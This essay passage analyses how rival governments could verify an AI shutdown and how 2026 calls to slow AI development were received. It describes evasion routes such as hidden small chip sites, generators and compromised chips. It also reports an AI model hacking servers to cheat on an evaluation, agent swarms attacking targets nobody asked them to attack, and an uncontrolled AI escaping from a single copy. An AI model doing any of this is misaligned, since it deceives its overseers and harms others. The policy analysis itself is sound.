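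Even after it retreated from Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union could still defend itself with thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. Osgood had insisted on keeping such a reserve from the start. Nixon had one too, so he could renounce germ weapons without waiting for Moscow. A minister whose country depends on its AI for defence has no such reserve unless the country builds one first, for example by learning to protect its networks without the AI. The minister could then risk a shutdown large enough to be credible.

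## Which signs of an AI shutdown could a rival check?

When one minister announces that an AI is off, a rival minister has to judge whether it is really off and whether the first minister wants it to stay off. Knowing whether it is off helps the rival judge what the first minister wants only if a government that wanted the lead would have been less likely to switch its AI off.

AI systems also stop for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as outages. Suppose minister A's trust in minister B is 0.50. A thinks that in any given month a trustworthy government would have a 10 percent chance of switching off its AI, and an untrustworthy one a 1 percent chance. If AI systems stopped only when deliberately shut down, seeing B's system stop would raise A's trust to 0.91. If either kind of government also had a 5 percent chance of an outage that month, A's trust would rise only to 0.71.

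B can rule out an outage by announcing the date beforehand, as Osgood's plan required. An announcement is weaker evidence against a shortage of chips or electricity, because B might have seen the shortage coming and taken credit for a shutdown it couldn't avoid. To rule that out, A would need to know that B had enough chips and electricity to keep the system running.

Commercial decisions are just as ambiguous. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI. They counted Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a costly signal of restraint. But a competitor could have taken the delay to mean that Claude wasn't ready. Foreign governments may also see a company's decision as official policy. Patell and Guest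 cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

If A can find out quickly enough what B is doing, it may not need to know what B wants. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state doesn't need trust when it can detect cheating and respond at once.

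The untrustworthy government in the earlier example valued M at 10, L at 14 and R at 0. Suppose these values are for a whole month and the gains from leading build up evenly. If A can notice a restart and get its own system running again within three days, B leads for only a tenth of the month, and both systems run for the rest. Cheating is then worth 1.4 to B instead of 14, so even a B that wanted the lead would do better to stay off. But the argument fails if B could do lasting damage in those three days, for example by disabling A's system before A could restart it.

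### Checking a site that the rival knows about

Publicly halting a named system is the easiest sign to give. If the system serves the public, a rival can confirm the halt by trying to use it. But the rival can't see whether the government has kept a private copy running, or whether the same model is running under another name. Companies already retire models routinely, and a halt like this can be reversed within minutes.

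Readings of electricity and heat are harder to fake. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which ends up as heat. If the operator cuts power to the whole building, heat-sensing satellites should be able to detect the drop without anyone's permission. Electricity records would confirm it if the utility cooperated. An operator who secretly kept the chips running on generators would still have to get rid of the heat.

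The building that houses a dangerous AI may also run hospital software, banking and a weather service. If a government switches off only the AI, the building's power reading might hardly change. Cutting power to the whole building would be much more disruptive, because it would stop the other services too.

A rival could partly check a shutdown by examining network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how the operator used the machines. It would reveal much less about an AI that worked entirely inside the building, and the method doesn't cover undeclared sites.

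The most detailed plan for such checks is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would mainly pause development, banning large training runs but letting people keep using existing AI systems.

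Some verification tools would be little use to a minister who fears an AI system that already exists. With the methods of 2025, for instance, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore prevent training by insisting on slow cables, but the finished model would still run.

Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing anything dangerous. Where inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off. Inspectors or other approved methods would then continually confirm that the chips stayed off.

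*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also treats complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when other checks leave doubt. If all the chips are in a monitored building, the operator can cut their power from a single point. A complete shutdown of a known site is therefore one of the easier things to verify, while a selective shutdown is one of the hardest.

### Copies and hidden sites

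A rival that has confirmed that ten known data centres are switched off still can't rule out an unknown eleventh. It might be small, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s to go unmonitored, partly because few individuals own more and partly because smaller groups would be even harder to find. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. So the largest unmonitored group the draft allows could hold a copy of a very large model. The last column of the table uses the same arithmetic for bigger sites, and the descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

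| H100s at the site | Power | What it looks like from outside | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | About 600 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | About 60 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 6 |

One program for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that deliberately hides a site may also be better at avoiding detection, and they think nobody could completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

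Cheats might also hide data centres in unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) investigates whether heat, sound or images would reveal one there. It is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre big enough to train a leading model, but one that only had to run an existing model could be much smaller.

Counting chips is another way to look for hidden sites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

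Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to list the location, type and quantity of its chips, including any serial numbers it had. It would then update the list at least every 90 days. Rivals could compare the list with sales records and visit the sites. A country could best cheat by leaving out smuggled chips or reporting working ones as broken. To address false reports of broken chips, the draft counts all broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

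If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. This might work for racks of chips, which are heavy, but it would work less well for the model, which fits on a pocket-sized disk.

Every member of the treaty's executive council would also have to agree to the inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the country asking would still not know what was in the building.

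A shutdown still has value despite these limits. A government that could run its AI on a million chips before and can secretly run it on 1,000 afterwards has given up most of its capacity. How much that reassures its rival depends on the danger. Sixty copies probably couldn't defend a whole country's networks, but they might be enough to find a serious weakness in the rival's networks. A system that its owners can't control might need only one copy to escape.

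### People inside the building

Inspectors who live near a data centre can notice things that a satellite can't, such as deliveries, night shifts and staff who seem too busy for a site that is meant to be shut down. Foreign inspectors have done similar work at weapons plants, including the missile factory at Votkinsk, but no government has yet let a rival's inspectors live beside its AI data centres.

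Most plans for AI treaties assume that governments would accept outside inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals lists it among those that include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and inspections at short notice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) warn that states can't confidently verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI until researchers have made significant progress on the tools.

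The closest working examples are inside companies. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access like that of its employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a future law to include embedded evaluators as one of its five elements.

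After a shutdown, people with this kind of access would probably notice if the staff were still using the system. METR has this access at both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had stopped. The companies would first have to change the terms that let them delay or redact its reports, because a system that can restart in hours requires immediate warning. Two rival governments have no one in METR's position.

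Evaluators invited by a company are also less convincing to a foreign government, because it has no say in who they are or how long they stay. The same is true of official testers. According to Digital Policy Alert, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Such tests might reassure Americans, but a Chinese minister who doubts the American government would have no reason to believe its testers.

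Insiders with no official role can also report cheating. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. A government that cheats needs engineers to restart an AI and keep it running, and some of them may fear the AI as much as the ministers do. But a hidden site with a few hundred chips needs few people, and the government can choose them for their loyalty.

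If the ministers also agree to pause development while the systems are off, they will have to check research as well as machines. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and notes that some aren't ready to use.

### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware guarantees would reduce the need for people to check a shutdown. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe attaching a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could give a rival proof of what the chip had been doing, or block it from running without permission. A rival would then learn of a restart immediately, or could prevent one.

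Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs probably have serious weaknesses, because chip makers hurry to release new products and defend them against thieves rather than governments. A government might also suspect a deliberate flaw, just as people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

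One remedy is to send everything through two processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is for each side to build the protective cases for the other's chips.

Testing would help catch sabotage in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly examining one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If a cheat had compromised 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The ministers face a harder problem, because a cheat who needed only 16 compromised chips, enough for one copy of a large model, would have a 1.6 percent chance of getting caught.

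The guarantees also cover only the chips that have them. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government, and another year or two to fit them to existing chips if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

### Deposits, shared warnings and demolition

A government could also back its promise by placing an asset in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the government complies. Patell and Guest classify escrow as speculative, and no such arrangement exists for AI.

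A government that hands over a copy of its model gives up nothing, because it can keep another. Chips are a better thing to hand over because the government can't copy them. If a neutral country held half of the government's chips, a secret restart would also be less useful. The government would have to trust that country to return the chips, and the rival would have to trust it not to return them early.

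Evidence that an AI has behaved dangerously can help show whether a government wants to switch it off, but not whether it has done so. If B shows A records of B's own system deceiving its operators, A can see why B might be afraid to keep running it even if A switched off its own. But B could easily invent such records, and even an untrustworthy B would want to frighten A into switching off. As with Aumann's promise, A learns little from the message because B would send it whether or not B was trustworthy.

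The evidence is more convincing if A can repeat the experiment on its own system, because A then doesn't have to believe B. If the two governments run the experiment together, each also knows what the other has seen. Amodei praises the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry such warnings but can't show that they are true.

Destroying chips is the hardest step to undo. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Destroying chips is also easier to verify than deleting files, because inspectors can watch a machine crush a chip but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. A country that wanted to cheat would give up its oldest chips, so the rival should check how much computing power remains rather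 than how much was destroyed.

These signs differ in what they would cost each type of government:

| Sign | Cost to a trustworthy side | Cost to an untrustworthy side | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public halt | Services the public used | Little, if a private copy keeps running | Yes |
| Power cut to a whole site | Everything else the site did | The same, plus its lead, unless it has a hidden site | Yes, for large sites |
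| Network records | Some secrecy | The same, plus a risk of exposure | Proposed |
| Chip register | Secrecy about its capacity | The same, plus the effort of hiding chips | Only private estimates |
| Rival's inspectors | Secrecy about the site | The same, plus a high risk of exposure | No |
| Hardware guarantees | More expensive chips | The same, plus the chance to restart secretly | No |
| Escrow | Little, if it gets the deposit back | The deposit, if it cheats | No |
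| Shared evidence | Embarrassment and some secrets | The same, but it gains if the rival stops | A hotline, in its early stages |
| Destroyed chips | Years of use and protection | The same, plus its hope of leading later | No |

A government with a hidden site could copy most of the signs available now without losing much. Inspectors and deposits would better distinguish such a government from one that has really shut down its AI, but they require an agreement first, and the distrust that keeps rivals from stopping may also keep them from signing one.

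### What an inspection gives away

A government may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but anything else it reveals may help the other side attack. If no level of monitoring is both revealing enough and safe enough, the two sides can't make a deal, even though both would gain from one.

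A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose a deal saves the two sides 10 between them by preventing an arms race. One side could spend 1 on cheating for a 10 percent chance of an advantage worth 60, an average gain of 5. The other side can offer a reward of up to 10 for complying, and withdraw the reward if the cheating succeeds or monitoring catches it. If monitoring catches a failed attempt with probability t, a cheat who was offered the full reward expects to lose 10 × (0.1 + 0.9t). The deal holds only if this loss is at least 5, which requires t to be at least about 0.44.

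If satellites would catch 30 percent of failed attempts and inspectors 60 percent, the deal needs inspectors. Suppose the inspectors also learn how to attack the site, and their government wants 3 of the 10 in reward in return for not using that knowledge, leaving 7. The cheat then expects to lose 0.64 × 7, or 4.48, which is less than the 5 it expects to gain, so the deal collapses.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure about Germany. The most successful agreement limited the building of large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

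After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Other governments could never be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

A government's refusal to admit inspectors may be weak evidence that it is cheating. If 60 percent of compliant governments and 90 percent of cheats would refuse, a rival that thought compliance 50 percent likely should lower its estimate only to 40 percent.

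Katzke and Futerman argue that a ban on developing superintelligence could largely avoid this problem. They rely on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspections expose the fewest secrets when inspectors can easily tell the two uses apart and the technology isn't yet integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous new data centres that satellites could see anyway, and nobody would depend on it yet. They also think the danger is so great that governments would accept some leaks.

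This argument doesn't apply to the ministers' AI, which already guards borders and computer networks. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both will be widespread. An inspector who checked what the ministers' AI was doing would learn how their country defends itself.

A complete shutdown avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors learn less from a machine that is off than from one that is running. They could measure the electricity entering the site and search vehicles at the gate without seeing what was on the chips. They would still learn where the building was and perhaps how to attack it, but the rival probably already knows that about a large data centre.

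This kind of shutdown also stops everything else in the building. A government that expects to want a shutdown could limit the disruption by moving the AI beforehand to buildings that do nothing else. But trucks full of chips leaving a data centre just before a shutdown would look like cheating to a suspicious rival. The draft treaty could help with this, since it would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips and would let inspectors watch the move.

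## How did rivals read the calls to slow AI in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, several leading American AI developers said AI was advancing too fast and asked others to slow down with them. They wanted to slow the development of new systems, not switch off existing ones. Their calls are still the nearest thing to a real test of reassurance between AI rivals, because competitors and a foreign government had to decide whether the callers wanted restraint or an advantage.

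### The calls and the first replies

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other top companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). A week earlier, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

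Few of the signatories wanted AI development to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that most wanted progress at least as fast as the petition's opponents wanted, and only wanted to avoid far faster progress. One commentator quoted there compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, made him worry that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers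 in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), within hours Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would take similar steps.

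Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted his prediction that such measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. In the same essay, he wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation.

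Reports disagree about which Chinese ministry replied to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the Commerce Ministry had called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes two separate replies. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay on September 14, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The Commerce Ministry was answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) also connects the Commerce Ministry's remarks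 with distillation, so Stan probably mixed up the two replies.

The harshest words came from the state-backed Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. Guo was milder. In the remarks the press quoted, he did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did, which would have revealed the most about what China wanted.

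The American government was no keener on a slowdown. President Trump said on September 13 that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Altman had suggested that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they made, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

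### Two meetings, a delay and a forum

Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they had agreed to a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control."

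Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classed these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. They would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the countries, and they came with no means of verification or enforcement. They could still help with the kind of error in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, where neither minister knew what the other thought it had seen. For example, a government that had lost control of an AI could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But an untrustworthy government would also want such a channel, so agreeing to one reveals very little about either side's preferences.

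The two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

Then, on November 30, Amodei announced an actual delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to protect its model's files better, clean up some of its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. In an essay published the same day, Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost".

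Two days later, senior Chinese advisers rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than a handful of chief executives, to set the pace. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. Faisal's account relies on a South China Morning Post report of December 3.

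### Did American developers reassure each other?

The calls at least got a friendly reception among American developers. But it is easy to agree in public, and any developer gains if its competitors slow down, whether or not it intends to do so itself. Amodei's call resembles the invitation that Farrell and Rabin discussed, in which a firm offers to cut its output if its competitor does. He also wrote that some of the most useful coordination would need government support, presumably because of antitrust law.

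A call to slow down is harder to interpret when it comes from the company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader that wanted only to stay ahead would like everyone to slow down. So would a sincere leader, since in the model by Roussel and colleagues a frontrunner with a large enough lead is the side more likely to pause. If Karpf is right about who was winning, Altman's agreement is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than Amodei's call, because a company that slows down while behind may stay behind.

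Chinese analysts thought the companies' behaviour contradicted their words. The Global Times listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. These facts justify some suspicion, but less than the newspaper claimed. OpenAI released the model in early September, before Amodei published his essay, so the release isn't evidence that Altman broke his word. Companies also use computing power to run existing models and do safety research, although few would buy this much if they expected to develop new models much more slowly.

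The record looked better by the end of November, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing down without waiting for each other. This is closer to Osgood's plan than to a pair of conditional pledges. Both companies had also let in outside evaluators, who might be able to confirm some of what they reported. But Anthropic's postponement is a weak signal to its competitors, because Anthropic has 18,000 security problems and good reasons of its own to fix them before training something more powerful.

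The developers may also agree so easily because they expect others to bear most of the cost. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. Liu Dian of Fudan University said the leading companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests, while smaller companies and latecomers would struggle. If so, the leading companies could all support pacing without trusting each other.

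### Why the essay didn't reassure China

Chinese commentators read the call for restraint and the demand for chip controls as parts of one policy. Technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made the point more gently to the Associated Press, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wanted Beijing's help with safety while restricting its access to chips.

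The two demands are less contradictory than Xiang claimed. A government might want a joint slowdown but not trust its rival to slow down too. Chip controls could make slowing down safer for that government, because a longer lead would leave it less exposed if the rival kept racing. But the same controls make slowing down more dangerous for the rival.

In the earlier example where M was 10, L 2, R 0 and E −10, each side had a trust threshold of 0.56. If the controls mainly change the outcome for a side that slows down alone, raising E to −5 for the United States and lowering it to −20 for China, the American threshold falls to 0.38 and the Chinese threshold rises to 0.71. This is a new form of the security dilemma, and the essay made it worse by announcing the purpose of the controls. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming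 advantage that Amodei wanted.

The demand for chip controls also changes what a rival can infer from a call for a slowdown. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that American developers want a joint slowdown rather than a longer lead. If 80 percent of sincere developers and 60 percent of insincere ones would call for a slowdown, the call alone should raise the official's estimate to 36 percent. Suppose also that 40 percent of the sincere callers and 80 percent of the insincere ones would add a demand for chip controls. After seeing both the call and the demand, the official should lower the estimate to 22 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a call for restraint, when paired with such a demand, can leave a rival more suspicious than before.

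Anthropic's record supports the same reading. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic called the chip controls "incredibly successful" and set out what was needed to keep America ahead. Soon after the September essay, Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In his November essay, he welcomed the incident channel but described the international part of his plan as coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls". A Chinese reader who had hoped he would drop the demand for export controls after September would have been disappointed.

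Some Chinese observers may have been impossible to reassure in this way. The experts Qi interviewed saw both Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as expressions of the same wish to contain China. Anyone who expects a hostile America to do both can't learn anything about its intentions from either. By contrast, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) described Amodei's proposal as a favour to Beijing.

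Amodei also couldn't promise anything on behalf of the United States. Foreign governments sometimes treat a company's actions as official policy, but Trump rejected the proposal within two days. Even a Chinese official who fully believed the essay would have had little reason to think the American government would slow down.

### How much did the delay cost?

Anthropic's six-week delay was at least an action, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced AI 2027, estimated its effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

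Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

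These figures don't directly measure how much the sender of a signal gives up. A company could lose a lot of revenue by releasing a model six weeks late, even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later as a result. But a Chinese official would mainly want to know how much of the American lead Anthropic had given up, and a company determined to keep that lead could easily give up two or three days. Part of the delay even protects the lead, since better security makes the model harder for anyone, including China, to steal.

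Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to "signal seriousness to China". It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

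The group wants China involved because it expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland understands him to mean that a US slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't quite say so. If Amodei thinks this, he has less need to reassure Beijing, and his willingness to combine restraint with chip controls makes more sense.

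A real pause would be a much better signal than a six-week delay, because a side that wanted to lead would have to give up part of what it most wanted. It would also be much harder to arrange. If a single company paused, the main effect would be to reassure its American competitors that they could overtake it, so the government would have to make them all pause, and Trump had just rejected much weaker measures. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing is a discouraging precedent, but it failed because the Reagan administration wanted to keep testing whatever the Soviets did. The value of an American pause therefore depends on whether China has refused to slow down for a similar reason.

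### Perhaps both would slow down and don't know it

Some of the evidence resembles the perceptual dilemma Plous found between the superpowers. Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down and that all of them "want others to slow down while they keep running". So each expected the other side to want to lead alone. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, accused the Americans of mirror-imaging, or assuming that others will treat them as they would treat others.

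Some people in both the US and China are also worried about AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in 2023.

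But Plous had answers in which each side ranked mutual disarmament first, and there are no comparable answers about AI. Neither government has said that it would slow down if the other did. The Americans who called for restraint don't control US policy, and Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The United States and China may mean different things by a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei described pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and therefore wants Washington to be ready to threaten China. An American who wants to freeze the current ranking and a Chinese official who wants to catch up first could both sincerely favour slowing down. Each would be right that the other's version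 was worse for them, so better reassurance wouldn't remove the disagreement.

### Perhaps one of them wants to keep going

Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is the clearest sign that an American leader prefers L to M. Consistent with this, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a cable dated July 16 to promote American AI and to describe attempts to build rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources. For China, Lonergan points to the latest five-year plan, in which AI is central and the country's goal is to "seize the commanding heights" in science.

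Johnson's refusal is weaker evidence. He objected to a moratorium because China would get ahead, but someone who would accept a joint moratorium could have said the same if they expected China to keep racing. Much of the American talk about beating China is ambiguous in this way.

Gao's statement is harder to explain as fear of being exploited. He said that China should not restrict AI development "simply because of one concern or another", whatever the Americans did. Taken literally, this means he would rather both sides continue than both slow down, as in the game Deadlock. But he is an adviser, not a decision-maker, and he was responding to companies from the leading country. He might have rejected their call even if he privately favoured a deal between equals.

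### Perhaps they disagree about the danger

In October Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that people in the Chinese market probably feel the risks of AI much less than people in the American industry do, according to *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). He said Chinese developers should catch up first, and that they would come to the same judgment as the Americans once their models were good enough to reveal the dangers.

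This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a government that isn't worried enough about a catastrophe races whatever its rival does. Showing such a government that its rival is trustworthy wouldn't stop it from racing. It would need evidence of the danger, and it has reason to doubt evidence from a company that sells the technology and wants its competitors restrained.

Xu's account has a weakness. By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on the ranking in Stanford's AI Index. If Chinese models are that close, their developers should be seeing much of what worries Amodei. They may not look as hard. Hajdari reports that many of them lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. American companies may also have learned more from internal models that don't appear in public rankings.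 The disagreement isn't simply between the two countries, however. Trump seems less worried than Amodei, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned the Hong Kong forum that developers might not know beforehand when a model would exceed its limits.

If China's leaders do underestimate the danger, a real American pause could help in a way that an essay can't, because giving up part of its lead would show that the United States believed its own warnings. Showing that belief may be part of what Lifland means by seriousness.

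Beijing may also want something from AI other than to reach general AI first. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the idea that whoever first reaches something like general AI wins everything comes largely from American policymakers and think tanks. In a July conference speech, Xi called AI an important driver of "shared prosperity and common security", according to the Hong Kong government's summary (HKSAR Government, 2026). At the same conference, he launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

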